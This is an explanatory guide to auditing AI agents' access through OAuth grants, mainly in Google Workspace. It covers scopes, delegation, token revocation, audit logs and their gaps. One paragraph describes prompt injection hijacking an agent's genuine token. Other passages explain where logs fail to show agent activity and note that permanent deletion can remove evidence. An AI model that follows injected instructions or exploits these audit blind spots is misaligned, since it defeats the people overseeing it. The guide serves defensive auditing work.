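# Auditing what AI agents can reach through OAuth grants

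## How OAuth lets an AI agent act in someone's account

OAuth is a protocol that lets a person or an administrator allow an application to act in an account without giving it the password. Before OAuth, an application that needed someone's data asked for their password and stored it, typically in clear text. The application could then do anything the person could, and the person could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives these problems as the reason for the protocol. Under OAuth, each application gets its own credential with a stated scope and lifetime, which the person can revoke without affecting other applications.

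Companies now also use OAuth for AI agents, software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through other systems, such as reading mail or changing code. A mail service treats an agent like any other application. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes the ordinary OAuth consent flow as the primary way agents get authority over consumer services such as email. An audit of what an agent can do in a company's accounts therefore starts with OAuth records. Those records won't show an agent that works a browser through its screen in a session where the user has already signed in, because that agent needs no OAuth permission.

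### From the connect button to the first message

Ana works in purchasing and wants an assistant to sort her work mail and draft replies. Giving it access through OAuth involves four parties. Ana is the user, and the assistant is the application, which the standard calls the client. An authorization server signs Ana in, lets her approve or deny the assistant's access, and issues credentials if she approves. A resource server holds the mail. One company may run both servers, as Google does for its own services.

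Before Ana uses the assistant, its supplier registers the application with the mail platform and receives a client ID, which identifies the application in the platform's grants and logs. The client ID is public and can be copied, so Hardt forbids the authorization server to accept it alone as proof of identity. An assistant that runs on its supplier's servers also holds a secret or a key to prove its identity, which makes it a "confidential client". Software that runs on Ana's laptop is a "public client" because it cannot keep a secret from her.

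When Ana presses the connect button, the assistant sends her browser to the authorization server with its client ID, a return address and the scopes it is requesting. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail, and usually covers a kind of operation rather than a particular item. OAuth represents scopes as a space-separated list of strings, and each platform defines its own.

The authorization server signs Ana in and shows her a consent screen with the application's publisher and the permissions it requests. Her approval is the consent. Her password goes to the authorization server and never to the assistant. She may also approve less than the assistant requested: Google tells developers to compare the scopes that come back with the scopes they need, and to switch off any feature that lacks its permission. An auditor who finds only the request therefore does not yet know what Ana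 allowed. The approval creates a grant, the stored record that this application may use these scopes for Ana. (The standard uses "authorization grant" for something narrower, the temporary credential that the application trades for a token.)

The browser returns to the assistant with an authorization code. The code works only once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes. If someone presents it a second time, the authorization server must refuse the request and should revoke any tokens it has already issued for that code. The assistant's server sends the code directly to the authorization server, proves its identity with its secret, and receives an access token and, if the platform allows it, a refresh token. Using a code keeps the tokens out of Ana's browser.

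An access token is a short-lived credential that an application sends with each request. When the assistant fetches Ana's messages, it puts the token in the request's header. The resource server checks that the token is still valid and that its scopes cover the request, then returns the messages. Access tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. When the token expires, after about an hour, the assistant uses its refresh token, a longer-lived credential, to get a new one, so it can keep reading Ana's mail even when she is asleep or on holiday.

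Hardt's standard defines the messages these parties exchange, but whoever runs each server decides what to log. The table below lists the records each step can leave, inferred from which party handles that step. Platforms differ in which records they keep and for how long.

| Step | Record it can leave | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Client ID, publisher, return addresses | Platform, supplier |
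| Redirect | Client ID and requested scopes | Authorization server, supplier |
| Sign-in and consent | Sign-in event, consent event, the grant itself | Authorization server |
| Code exchange | Issue of the first tokens to a client ID | Authorization server, supplier |
| API call | Time, operation, item, user, perhaps client ID | Resource server, supplier |
| Refresh | Issue of a new access token | Authorization server, supplier |
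| Revocation | Withdrawal of a token or a grant | Authorization server |
| The model's choice of action | Instruction, tool call, result | Supplier |

The token trail consists of the entries for authorization, issue, use and revocation, which are kept in different places and prove different things. Refresh tokens go only to the authorization server, so an hourly series of refresh entries proves that the assistant stayed connected, but not which messages it read. For that, the auditor needs the resource server's log, and an entry there helps only if it names the application as well as Ana. The information for such an entry often exists. For example, access tokens on Microsoft's platform contain details about the application, according to Microsoft's *Authentication and authorization basics*. Even so, South finds that agents' actions often cannot be distinguished from the user's own.

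A missing consent event is weak evidence too that an agent lacks access. An administrator can approve an application for everyone in the organization, and Microsoft also lets the owner of a resource preauthorize an application so that users see no prompt. The assistant may have access to the mailboxes of all Ana's colleagues even if none of them approved it themselves.

### Access for a user and access without one

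Ana's assistant has user-delegated access, which means it acts for a particular user and cannot do more than that user is allowed to do. The alternative is service access, in which the application acts under its own identity with no user present.

The two forms of Microsoft's Files.Read.All permission give very different access. In Microsoft's example, an application holds the user-delegated version on behalf of an employee named Tom. Despite the "All", the application can read only files Tom can already open: those he created or owns, those shared with him or with a team he belongs to, and those an administrative role lets him open. If the company gave the service version to an agent that summarizes contracts overnight, that agent could read any file in the organization.

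Ana can usually approve access to her own data, unless company policy stops her, but only an administrator can approve service access. The application then presents its own credential to the authorization server and receives an access token, without a redirect or an authorization code. Hardt advises against issuing a refresh token here, and the application doesn't need one because it can present its credential again. Google offers a version of this in which the application has its own account, called a service account, and signs its token requests with a private key. Nobody needs to be signed in, and the resulting log entries may not include a person's name.

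An auditor needs to know the type of access before interpreting the scope, because "read files" on a list of grants could mean one employee's folders or the whole company's.

### Working out effective reach

An agent's effective reach is the data it can access and the actions it can take after scopes, user rights and resource restrictions are applied. Under a user-delegated grant, the agent can perform the operations its scopes allow on the items the user can open. With service access, it can perform the operations its scopes allow on everything in the organization except what a resource restriction excludes. If an agent has several grants, its effective reach is the union of what each one allows.

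The rule is easier to apply with care if one writes it as sets of pairs, each pair an operation $o$ and an item $x$. For a user-delegated grant $g$ that an agent holds for user $u$, the reach at time $t$ is

$$R_g(t) = \{(o,x) : \text{scopes of } g \text{ allow } o \text{ on } x,\ \text{and } u \text{ may do } o \text{ to } x \text{ at } t\}$$

For a service grant it is

$$R_g(t) = \{(o,x) : \text{scopes of } g \text{ allow } o \text{ on } x,\ \text{and no restriction excludes } x \text{ at } t\}$$

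where $x$ ranges over everything the organization has in that service. The agent's total reach is $R(t) = \bigcup_g R_g(t)$. Where a platform can tie a user-delegated grant to particular items, that limit narrows the first set as well.

The first formula is an intersection. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* draws it as a Venn diagram in which the effective permission is the overlap between what the user may do and what the application may do. The overlap applies to the operation as well as to the item. If Ana can open a price list but not edit it, an assistant with a scope for writing files can read the list but cannot change it. Microsoft gives the example of an application that an administrator has approved to update every user's profile. An ordinary employee still cannot use it to change a colleague's profile, but someone who has the right to change that profile can.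 One organization-wide grant therefore reaches further for users who have more rights.

An agent can reach only what both its scopes and the user's own rights allow, and these are kept in different systems. The authorization server stores the scopes. The user's rights come from file sharing, group membership and roles, and the resource server decides each request, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out in a framework for authorizing agents. An export of all grants therefore shows the scopes but not the user's rights.

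It also explains how an agent's reach can change while its grant stays the same. Suppose Ana's assistant may read files too. On Tuesday a manager adds Ana to the team that negotiates with a steel supplier, which gives her access to the team's folder. The assistant can read that folder on its next request without asking for new consent, and the grant still shows the same client ID, scopes and date. The manager may not know that the assistant exists. When Ana leaves the team, the assistant loses access to the folder, and again the grant does not change. Anyone reconstructing an incident must therefore establish what rights Ana had that day, and a quarterly review that compares lists of grants will miss these changes. Service access changes more simply, because it includes every new file unless a restriction excludes it.

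Restrictions can greatly reduce what an application can reach. Some Microsoft services let an authorized user give an application access to one team's data without giving it access to every team's. Microsoft also states the limit in the names of some permissions, such as one that lets an application manage only the applications it created. But according to Microsoft, an application can gain access without an OAuth grant if someone makes it the owner of a resource or assigns it an administrative role, so OAuth grants alone give only a lower bound on what it can reach.

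The union of an agent's grants correctly counts each single operation the agent can perform, but it leaves out what the agent can do by combining them. An agent with one grant to read mail and another to post to a public code repository can copy a confidential message from the mailbox to the repository, although neither grant looks alarming alone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on such combinations as one of two principal gaps that remain open.

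### Expiry, revocation and password changes

The access token, the refresh token and the grant can end at different times. Much confusion about "cutting off" an agent comes from treating them as one.

Access tokens expire soonest, after an hour by default on Microsoft's platform. Refresh tokens there last 24 hours for applications that run entirely inside a web page and 90 days for all others. Each use brings a new refresh token, so an assistant that checks mail daily can keep its access well past 90 days. Microsoft tells developers to delete the old refresh token securely but does not revoke it, so a forgotten copy in a backup may still work. One grant can also have many active tokens at once. Google allows up to 100 refresh tokens per account and client ID, and when an application creates one more, the oldest stops working without warning.

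Revocation means ending a token or grant before it would otherwise expire. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (2013) lets an application tell the authorization server that it no longer needs a token. The server then invalidates that token and, where applicable, others based on the same authorization. Users and administrators can usually revoke access too. According to Microsoft, after an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, an application with a valid access token keeps its access until that token expires. Continuous access evaluation lets Microsoft's services reject a token almost immediately, but only for applications that support it. With other applications, activity may continue for about an hour after the revocation entry in the log, and an auditor should not treat it as proof that the revocation failed.

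Changing the password is the least reliable way to cut off an agent's access. If Ana changes hers, her assistant may keep its access because it uses a refresh token and its own secret, not her password. According to a table Microsoft publishes, a confidential client's refresh token stays valid when the password expires, when the user changes it and when the user resets it through self-service. It also stays valid when an administrator resets the password in the Azure portal, but the same reset in the Microsoft Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center revokes the token. An explicit command to revoke all of the user's refresh tokens works in every case.

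Google, by contrast, cuts off most mail applications when the user changes their password. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password invalidates both access and refresh tokens for applications that use mail scopes, and they stop syncing until the user signs in again. Google exempts applications built on Apps Script, its own scripting service, even when they read mail. So if Ana changed her password, a typical mail assistant would lose access on Google but keep running on the other platform.

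Revoking tokens can also leave the grant in place. When a user signs in to an application, Microsoft looks for an earlier consent and shows the consent screen only if it finds none. If an administrator revokes Ana's tokens and does nothing else, she can sign in to the assistant again and it can receive new tokens under the old grant, with no second consent event in the log. Someone has to remove the grant to end the arrangement. An agent with service access does not depend on any employee's account, so if Ana had arranged for the overnight contract agent and then left the company, disabling her account would not stop it.

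### Scopes when a model picks the operations

A conventional program's list of scopes is a fair guide to its behaviour, because the developer can derive the list from the code. Microsoft advises developers to do this. If they have written no code to update a user's profile, they should not request permission to update it. A calendar tool that reads appointments and prints a weekly plan will do the same next week. Its scope may allow more, but someone can inspect the program to find out which part of the permission it uses.

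Inspecting an AI agent's code does not show which operations it will perform, because the model picks them at run time based on the user's request and whatever it has read. South contrasts a button click or completed form, which records what the user meant, with a long email thread forwarded with a vague instruction, from which the agent has to infer both the task and the limits of its authority. The developer cannot know in advance which operations will be necessary, and so is tempted to request broad scopes at the start. Google recommends requesting each permission when it is needed, for instance when the user presses "Add to Calendar", but a general-purpose assistant often has no such button.

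The text that steers the model may also come from a stranger. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a message or web page, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorization, because the attacker has no rights in Ana's mailbox and uses hers through the assistant. Every check in the OAuth flow can still pass, since the token is genuine, the scope covers the operation, and Ana did consent. They conclude that authorization must be decided at each tool call, when the agent tries to do something outside the model, rather than once at connection time.

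Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, locate the difficulty in the scope itself. A scope covers an operator, such as "transfer", and leaves out its operands, such as the amount and the recipient. If a user tells an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob, the bank can only offer permission to make transfers. The researchers simulated calls that kept the operator and altered the amount or redirected the payment, and every one of them passed a check based on scopes. That result follows from how scopes work, since the check does not look at amounts, and it gives no estimate of how often real agents go wrong. It does show what a permitted call is worth as evidence. The bank's log may well contain the amount and the recipient. It contains no record of what the user asked for, so nobody can tell from it whether the payment was the right one. (Authorizations limited to a single task are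 one proposed remedy.)

Scopes do not tie a conventional program to its purpose either. A dishonest calendar tool, or a thief with its token, can use the whole permission, so effective reach has the same formula for programs and agents. But an auditor can safely subtract less from an agent's reach. An honest program's habits justify some confidence that it left most of its reach unused, whereas one hostile email can change an honest agent's habits. The agent's product may narrow its reach somewhat, since the model can call only the tools the product offers, and an assistant without a tool for sending mail cannot send any. But the product does not limit someone who steals the token, who can send mail if the token has a scope for sending.

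Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to call outside tools and data sources. The protocol's documentation lists files, databases and search engines as examples. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how a developer puts data or functions behind an MCP server and the AI application connects to that server as a client.

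MCP can add a second authentication step. The agent authenticates to the MCP server, which must then authenticate to the mail service or code host behind it. South found that this second step is largely left to custom implementations. The mail service may then receive only the MCP server's client ID. Early MCP practice also let any client register itself automatically, which South criticizes for producing many anonymous clients. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July formally deprecated this in favour of metadata documents that describe the client. The old method still works for now, so auditors will continue to find client IDs that reveal little about the product behind them.

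### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to Ana's assistant, to the overnight contract agent and to a stolen token.

1. What did someone grant? The grant records answer this: which client ID, which scopes, user-delegated or service access, for whom, and on whose approval.
2. What can the agent reach? No record contains the answer. The auditor has to calculate it from the grants, the user's rights and any resource restrictions, for a stated date.
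3. What did the agent use? The resource server's log is the main source, with the supplier's own records beside it. Refresh entries show only that the agent stayed connected.
4. What can the auditor prove? This depends on which logs exist, how long the platform has kept them, and whether their entries name the agent or only the user. If a mail service does not log the reading of individual messages, an empty log is no proof that the assistant left them unread.

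## Google Workspace: third-party grants, domain-wide delegation and the OAuth log

Google Workspace is the version of Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Google's other office services that organizations buy for their staff. If Ana's company uses it, an administrator can look for her assistant in the Admin console, which lists applications, and through a programming interface that lists the tokens each user has issued. The console also separately lists service accounts that may act as any user in the company. An agent on that list can read Ana's mail without a token from her.

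### Listing the grants

The app access pages in the Google Admin console, under API controls in the security menu, list the applications that have requested employees' Google data, how many people use each one, and which Google services it requests access to. Administrators can trust, limit or block each application there. KBY Technologies' *Google Workspace AI Agents* (2026), a news article about Google's new rules for agents, recommends starting with these pages to find AI tools that staff have connected.

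A setting on these pages is a policy, not a grant. An application may be trusted even though nobody has connected it. An application that no administrator has reviewed may hold grants from hundreds of employees if the company's default policy lets staff connect any application they like.

An administrator can list the grants with tokens.list, a call in Google's Directory API. According to Google's *Method* page for the call, each request names one user, by email address or user ID, and returns the tokens that user has issued to third-party applications. The call can't cover a whole organization at once, so in a company of 2,000 people, a script has to fetch the list of users, make 2,000 calls and group the results by client ID. The script belongs in the inventory too, because it needs a powerful scope, admin.directory.user.security, which also lets it delete users' tokens.

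A record for Ana's assistant might look like this (the values are invented):

```
clientId:     482000000000-abc.apps.googleusercontent.com
displayText:  Inbox Helper
scopes:       gmail.readonly, drive.readonly
userKey:      Ana's user ID
anonymous:    false
nativeApp:    false
```

Real records give each scope as a full web address. Apart from two technical labels, these are all the fields that Google's *REST Resource* page for tokens defines. Although the record is called a token, it seems to describe all of the application's access, since the matching delete call removes every access token that the user issued to that application. The "anonymous" field is easy to misread because Google introduces it as showing whether the application is registered, but "true" means that the client ID is anonymous. "nativeApp" is true for software installed on a computer or phone, which can help to distinguish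 an agent on Ana's laptop from one on a supplier's servers.

The record has no field for the application's publisher, the date of the grant, its last use, or the person who approved it. An auditor who finds "Inbox Helper" among Ana's tokens can see what the application is allowed to do, but not whose servers hold the token or when they last used it.

The display name doesn't reliably identify an application's publisher, because the developer types it in. In one of its own tutorials on setting up an agent, Google tells developers to register an application under the name "Google Workspace MCP Servers". If they do, the resulting grant will look like Google's but belong to someone else.

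The client ID is more reliable, but it identifies a registration and not necessarily the company behind the agent. SecureAuth's *Google Workspace* guide, for customers who connect agents through its product, tells them to create the OAuth client in their own Google Cloud project so that they control consent and revocation. That is sensible, but the client ID then leads back to the customer, even though another company's software uses the token. The digits before the hyphen in a client ID are the number of the Google Cloud project that registered it, so the administrator can check whether the project belongs to their own company. If it does, they can ask the project's owner which product received the credentials.

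The auditor has to get the dates of a grant from elsewhere. If the company saves the results of tokens.list every Monday, a new client ID shows that someone created the grant during the past week, and the OAuth log may give the minute. Without saved copies, the auditor has only the log, which may not go back far enough. On Google's side, only the log of API calls shows when a grant was last used, and many editions of Workspace lack that log.

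### What common scopes allow

The next step is to read the scopes in the record, because some Google scopes allow much more than their names suggest. The table shows what each one allows in Ana's account, within the limits of her own permissions.

| Scope | What the application can do |
|---|---|
| drive | Read, edit, create, delete and share files throughout Ana's Drive |
| drive.readonly | Read and download every file Ana can open |
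| drive.file | Read and change only the files it created or Ana picked for it |
| gmail.readonly | Read every message, draft and attachment |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send mail |
| gmail.modify | Read, draft, send and label mail, and move it to Trash |
| mail.google.com | All of the above for mail, and permanent deletion |

For someone worried about leaks, drive.readonly is nearly as serious as drive, because both let an agent read every file that Ana can open. With drive, the agent can also damage or share files, for example by deleting a folder or giving an outside address access to a contract without downloading it.

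Unlike the other two Drive scopes, drive.file is tied to particular files. The grant doesn't list those files, and more can be added later. skills.sh's *gws-shared*, a reference for an agent's Workspace tools, describes document tools that use drive.file and a tool that opens Google's file picker to request more files. If Ana picks the price lists in the steel supplier's folder one by one, each click gives the agent access to another file, but tokens.list returns the same line as before. An auditor should still prefer to find drive.file over the other two scopes, because the agent starts with no access to existing files.

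Gmail has no comparable scope for limiting access to particular messages. With gmail.readonly, an assistant can read the whole mailbox, even if Ana wanted help only with this week's invoices. It cannot send or delete messages, but it can read password-reset emails, so whoever controls the token may be able to get into other services that send reset links to Ana's address.

The scope gmail.compose covers both writing drafts and sending mail, and Gmail offers no scope for drafts alone. An assistant that only saves drafts therefore holds a token that someone could steal and use to send mail.

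The full-access Gmail scope, mail.google.com, also allows permanent deletion that skips the Trash folder. Google's log search can look into a message's data only while the message exists, according to *OAuth log events*, a Google help page for administrators. An agent with full Gmail access, or someone who has taken it over, could therefore remove part of the evidence of what the agent did by permanently deleting messages.

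### Domain-wide delegation

Ana herself approved the grants described so far. With domain-wide delegation, a senior administrator lets a service account act as any user in the organization, and users never see a consent screen. Companies use it for backup, legal searches and migration, and an agent that works through everyone's mailbox overnight could use it too.

Domain-wide delegation takes four steps. A developer creates a service account in a Google Cloud project and gets a private key for it. A super administrator, the highest rank in Workspace, enters the account's client ID and a list of scopes on the domain-wide delegation page, which is also under API controls. To get data, the application creates a request containing its own identity, the scopes, and the email address of the user it will act as, and signs the request with the key. Google checks the signature and the delegation entry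 and returns an access token for that user. The application can then make the same request for another user.

Each token respects the rights of the user it names, so delegation looks like user-delegated access if one examines a single call. But the application picks the user. For a delegation $d$ and the set $U$ of all users in the organization, the reach is

$$R_d(t) = \bigcup_{u \in U} \{(o,x) : \text{scopes of } d \text{ allow } o \text{ on } x,\ \text{and } u \text{ may do } o \text{ to } x \text{ at } t\}$$

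An app with domain-wide delegation for drive.readonly can read every file that at least one employee can open, including the chief executive's. Google offers no setting that confines a delegation to one department, so the only way to narrow the access is to grant fewer scopes. An auditor should treat the delegation as access to nearly everything in the services its scopes cover.

A review based on tokens.list can miss access granted through domain-wide delegation. The call returns tokens that "the specified user has issued", and under delegation Ana has issued none. An administrator could run the call for all 2,000 employees, find no sign of an agent that reads all their mail, and report that it has no access. The administrator also has to read each entry on the delegation page, which lists client IDs and scopes but doesn't explain why access was granted.

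The Admin log, which records changes that administrators make, helps to date an entry. Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace* lists among that log's operations authorizeApiClientAccess, the event for adding a delegation, and removeApiClientAccess, the event for removing one. Both events give the time and the administrator who acted. If a delegation is years old, the event has probably expired and only the entry on the page remains.

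The page also cannot show who is able to use the delegation. Anyone who holds the service account's private key can use it, and anyone with the right to create keys in the Google Cloud project can make another one. The project may belong to a development team with looser rules than those for the Admin console. An audit that covers only Workspace will miss some of the people who can use the delegation.

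A service account without delegation has far less reach. It has an email address and can open files that people share with that address. Someone might share a folder with an agent this way, as they would with a colleague. Sharing creates no user grant or delegation entry, so the auditor must check the folder's sharing settings.

### The OAuth log, event by event

Google records OAuth token activity as OAuth log events. Administrators can search them in the Admin console's audit and investigation tool or fetch them through the Reports API with "token" as the application name. Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* defines five events.

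| Event | What happened | Details beyond the application and client ID |
|---|---|---|
| authorize | A user gave an application access | Scopes |
| activity | An application made an API call | API, method, Google product, response size |
| deny | Google refused an application access | Scopes, reason |
| request | Someone requested access to an application | Scopes, requester's address |
| revoke | Someone withdrew access | Scopes |

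An authorize event records when a user granted access, which tokens.list does not, and it keeps scopes that a later revocation removes from the current list. If Ana connected the assistant in March with gmail.readonly and approved mail.google.com in May, the log has a dated event for each approval, while tokens.list shows only the resulting access.

The deny event includes a field that gives one of four reasons: a block by an administrator, an attempt to use a restricted service, an age restriction in schools, or a block under context-aware access, a policy based on factors such as the user's device. A denial proves only that Google refused that attempt. The same product may have gained access under another client ID or may already have held an older grant.

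A "request" event appears to record an employee asking an administrator to allow an application, because its fields include the requester's email address and a type that separates individual from delegated requests. It does not record the redirect that starts every OAuth connection, although the name could suggest that to someone new to OAuth. A request event without a later authorize event is therefore a sign that somebody wanted an AI tool and perhaps went on to use it with a private account.

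The revoke event in the OAuth log gives the scopes and the application. When an administrator revokes a user's token, the Admin log records the operation as revoke3LoToken. An auditor who wants to know whether Ana or an administrator revoked the assistant's access should compare the two logs.

Most of the evidence of use is in the activity events, which Google's standard message describes in the form "application called method on behalf of user". Suppose the log shows 340 calls by Ana's assistant between two and three in the morning, all to the method that returns a Gmail message. The auditor can show that the assistant's credentials fetched messages from Ana's mailbox, when, and in what volume. The entries do not identify the messages. They also do not include scopes, so the auditor has to check the authorize events for the same user and client ID to learn which permission a call relied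 on.

Adding up the response sizes gives a rough ceiling on how much data left through the logged calls. A call that returned 3 kilobytes cannot have delivered a 10-megabyte drawing, and a total of 4 megabytes for the month makes it very unlikely that a thief copied Ana's entire Drive. A large total is harder to interpret, because fetching one file fifty times produces the same total as fetching fifty different files of the same size.

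The search tool's results can also mislead. By default, they cover only the last seven days. After a user is renamed, searching for the new name misses earlier events, so an employee who changed surnames appears to have a clean history. Exports stop at 100,000 rows, or at 30 million for companies with the more advanced security investigation tool. The IP address may belong to a proxy, and it may be missing for events that no user triggered directly.

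Searching the log by client ID across all users avoids some of these problems and finds every employee who authorized the application within the period the log covers. It is the natural search when investigators publish the client ID of a compromised application, as they did in the Context.ai case of 2026.

### From a method to a file or a message

An auditor needs the Drive and Gmail logs to find out which file or message an activity event in the OAuth log refers to. Drive's log is organized by file, and an entry can give the file's title and ID, its owner, the user who acted, and the kind of action, such as viewing, editing, downloading or changing sharing settings. It can also identify the Google Cloud project of the application that acted, which the auditor can compare with the project behind the client ID. The OAuth log and Drive's log have no obvious shared ID for a single call, so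 the auditor has to match entries by user, application and time.

The strength of that match varies. Suppose the OAuth log shows that the assistant called Drive's download method for Ana at 03:12 and received 2.1 megabytes. Drive's log shows a download of "Steel prices 2027" under Ana's name in the same minute, the file is about that size, and the entry lists the assistant's project. There is little doubt that the assistant downloaded the file. If both entries are instead from 10:15, while Ana has the folder open in her browser, and the Drive entry has no application identifier, she may have downloaded the file herself.

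Gmail's log is organized by message, so an event can be traced to a specific one. In Google's example, an administrator searches Gmail log events and then deletes the messages found. The log is good evidence of what mail an agent sent, because it records the time and recipients, and a copy of the message usually exists in at least one mailbox. It is much weaker evidence of what an agent read. An application can fetch a message through the API without anyone opening it on a screen, and an auditor should not assume that every fetch is logged under that message.

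A company can test this before it needs the answer. An administrator can connect the assistant to a test account, have it read one marked message and one marked file and send one reply, then check the three logs the next day. If the message does not appear in Gmail's log, the company will be able to use Google's records to prove that an agent read mail, and how much, but perhaps not which messages. It would then need the assistant supplier's records for any list of those messages.

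### Which editions keep the evidence, and for how long

All this assumes that activity events exist. According to Google, API calls appear in the OAuth log only for customers of Enterprise Standard, Enterprise Plus, Education Standard, Education Plus and Cloud Identity Premium. A company on one of the Business editions can see that Ana authorized the assistant and later revoked its access, but it can't tell from the log what the assistant did in between, or whether it used the grant at all.

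A search for activity events in the security investigation tool can return nothing even when an agent has been active. Some editions, such as Frontline Standard, Frontline Plus and Enterprise Essentials Plus, have the tool but do not record API calls. Before relying on an empty result, the auditor should find at least one activity event from an application known to be in use.

Google keeps OAuth events in the Admin console for six months. A company that discovers a problem in October can look back to about April. A grant from February will still appear in tokens.list, but its authorize event will no longer be in the console. To keep records longer, the company can export them before they expire or turn on sharing with Google Cloud, which should be done early because it sends only new events to that platform's logging service.

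Sharing the OAuth log with Google Cloud may not keep its most useful events any longer than the Admin console does. According to Google Cloud, the OAuth audit writes Admin Activity and Data Access entries, and its definitions put API calls that read users' data under Data Access. By default, Google Cloud keeps Admin Activity logs for 400 days but Data Access logs for only 30. Unless someone extends the Data Access period, the copy in Google Cloud loses the API calls months before the Admin console does.

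### Fields that mark an agent

The OAuth log in the Admin console now has three attributes for AI agents. "By an agent" is true if an AI agent was involved in the action and false otherwise. "Agent info" holds the agent's ID, its display name and the product it belongs to. "User approved" is true if a user approved an action that an agent performed, and is otherwise blank.

Filtering on "By an agent" is not yet enough for an auditor to identify every call an agent makes. Google supports the agent product field only for flows in Workspace Studio, its own tool for building automations, and says it will add other agents later. Ana's assistant comes from another company, so "Agent info" stays empty even when the assistant calls Gmail. The same help page does not explain how Google sets the value of "By an agent", so "false" on a call from an outside assistant is weak evidence that software without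 a model made the call.

A blank in "User approved" can mean that nobody asked Ana, that the assistant asked her in its own window and Google never received her answer, or that she refused, since the field has no value for a refusal. An auditor can draw a conclusion only from "true", which applies to one action, whereas an authorize event applies to a whole set of permissions.

The description of the console's search includes the agent attributes, but the parameters that Google documents for the five events in the Reports API do not. A company that uses a script to copy events into its own system should check whether the agent fields arrive.

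For now, it is more reliable to keep a list of client IDs that belong to AI products and search for those, because this does not depend on Google having recognized the agent. The list takes work to maintain and goes out of date.

### The AI control center

On 4 May 2026 Google added an AI control center to the Admin console for Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus customers. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) describes four modules, which cover who is using AI, security settings for particular AI products, general protections such as classification labels and rules against data leaks, and Google's privacy and compliance commitments.

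At first, the usage figures covered Google's own services: Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Meet, Calendar, Chat and the Gemini app. Google announced further integrations with AI products from other companies, and marked some settings "Coming soon". An administrator who opened the page in May to find Ana's assistant was therefore looking in the wrong place. The control center helps administrators find settings that affect what agents can reach, such as a rule that blocks sharing of files that carry a certain label. It does not replace the app access pages, tokens.list or the delegation page as a list of grants.

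### Google's own route for agents from February 2027

A larger change is due on 1 February 2027. Until now, agents have usually reached Workspace through the same REST APIs that ordinary applications call. On 24 November 2026 Google released two alternatives for general use: MCP servers that Google hosts, for agents in the cloud or on the web, and the Workspace CLI, a command-line tool for agents that run in a terminal. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) presents both as managed ways to connect agents. Google also introduced a new contract for developers with them, the Workspace AI Tools Addendum.

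*Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) quotes the Addendum's central rule that a tool "must use a Google MCP" if it is an AI agent or if an AI model drives it. The Addendum also forbids developers to disguise an agent to avoid this rule. If a tool breaks either rule, Google may restrict its access or suspend the developer's account. A nightly backup or a fixed script without AI can keep using the REST APIs.

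The sentence that Smith quotes mentions MCP and not the command-line tool (CLI), but Google's public statements allow an agent in a terminal to use the CLI instead. According to KBY Technologies, *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) describes the Addendum as requiring either the MCP servers or the CLI. Thota and Calder are senior Google executives, and their post appeared on the day of the release. *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1* (gabrielanhaia, 2026) interprets the Workspace announcement the same way. An auditor can treat an agent that uses the CLI as following the rule, though a developer whose business depends on using the CLI might still want Google to confirm how the contract defines "a Google MCP".

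Sources agree less about what happens to an agent that ignores the deadline. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers* (Faisal, 2026) first reports that Google is shutting off direct access for agents, but later says that Google will only hold them to its lowest usage tier, whatever the developer pays. Smith describes the same limit and adds that the REST APIs will keep working for these agents, though slowly and in breach of the terms. The lowest tier allows 5,000 requests a day for each project and product. This will restrict a supplier with many customers far more than a thief with one token, who could still copy 5,000 messages a day if each request fetches one message.

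#### What will change in the records

The clearest gain is that agents must use dedicated client IDs. KBY Technologies reports that the MCP servers reject clients not meant for agents. At present, a sales application with a new AI feature may use one client ID for both its ordinary synchronization and its agent, so the log mixes their calls. With separate IDs, searching the log for the agent's ID would return only the agent's calls.

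Google's arrangement may also avoid a problem South found with MCP servers in general, which is that the service behind the server receives only the server's identity. In Google's tutorial, the developer sets up a consent screen and a client ID for the agent and adds ordinary scopes such as gmail.readonly. The grant should therefore carry the developer's client ID even though Google runs the server. But because the scopes are ordinary, they will look the same in tokens.list as before and won't show which route the agent takes.

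The agent's abilities on the new route depend on the tools Google offers there, which Smith lists for November 2026. The Gmail server can search and read mail, create drafts and apply labels, but only partners that Google selects can use the tools for sending, replying and forwarding. The Drive server can read and create files but cannot share or move them. Anthropic advertises that its connector for its assistant Claude can send mail and move files, so two assistants with identical scopes can differ in what they do, and the grant has no field for partner status.

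These tool lists can change without new consent. In May, *New* (2026), Google's announcement of a preview, listed permissions management among the Drive tools. The November announcement describes it as an advantage that agents that look up the available tools at runtime get Google's improvements automatically. If Google adds sending to the public Gmail server next summer, an agent that already holds gmail.compose could start sending mail under a grant that Ana approved when the agent could only draft. An auditor who relies on a tool's absence should record the date it was absent. As long as the REST APIs accept the token, its scopes remain the right measure of what a thief could do with it.

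Response sizes may become harder to interpret. One stated benefit of the MCP servers is that they can return summaries, whereas the REST APIs return raw data. Summaries reduce how much text leaves Google, but their size doesn't indicate how much material they cover, since 2 kilobytes could summarize one long contract or thirty messages. An auditor could still use response size to put an upper bound on how much the agent received, but not on how much Google's tool read to produce the response.

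Google says both routes will ask the user to confirm certain actions, such as sending mail, changing who can see a file, or editing in bulk. If Google records those answers in the "User approved" field, the field will be populated for many more agents than it is now. According to KBY Technologies, Google has also announced, without a date, approvals that expire and blocks on agents' access to chosen messages, files and folders. These blocks would act as resource restrictions, so an auditor would have to subtract the blocked items from what the scopes appear to allow.

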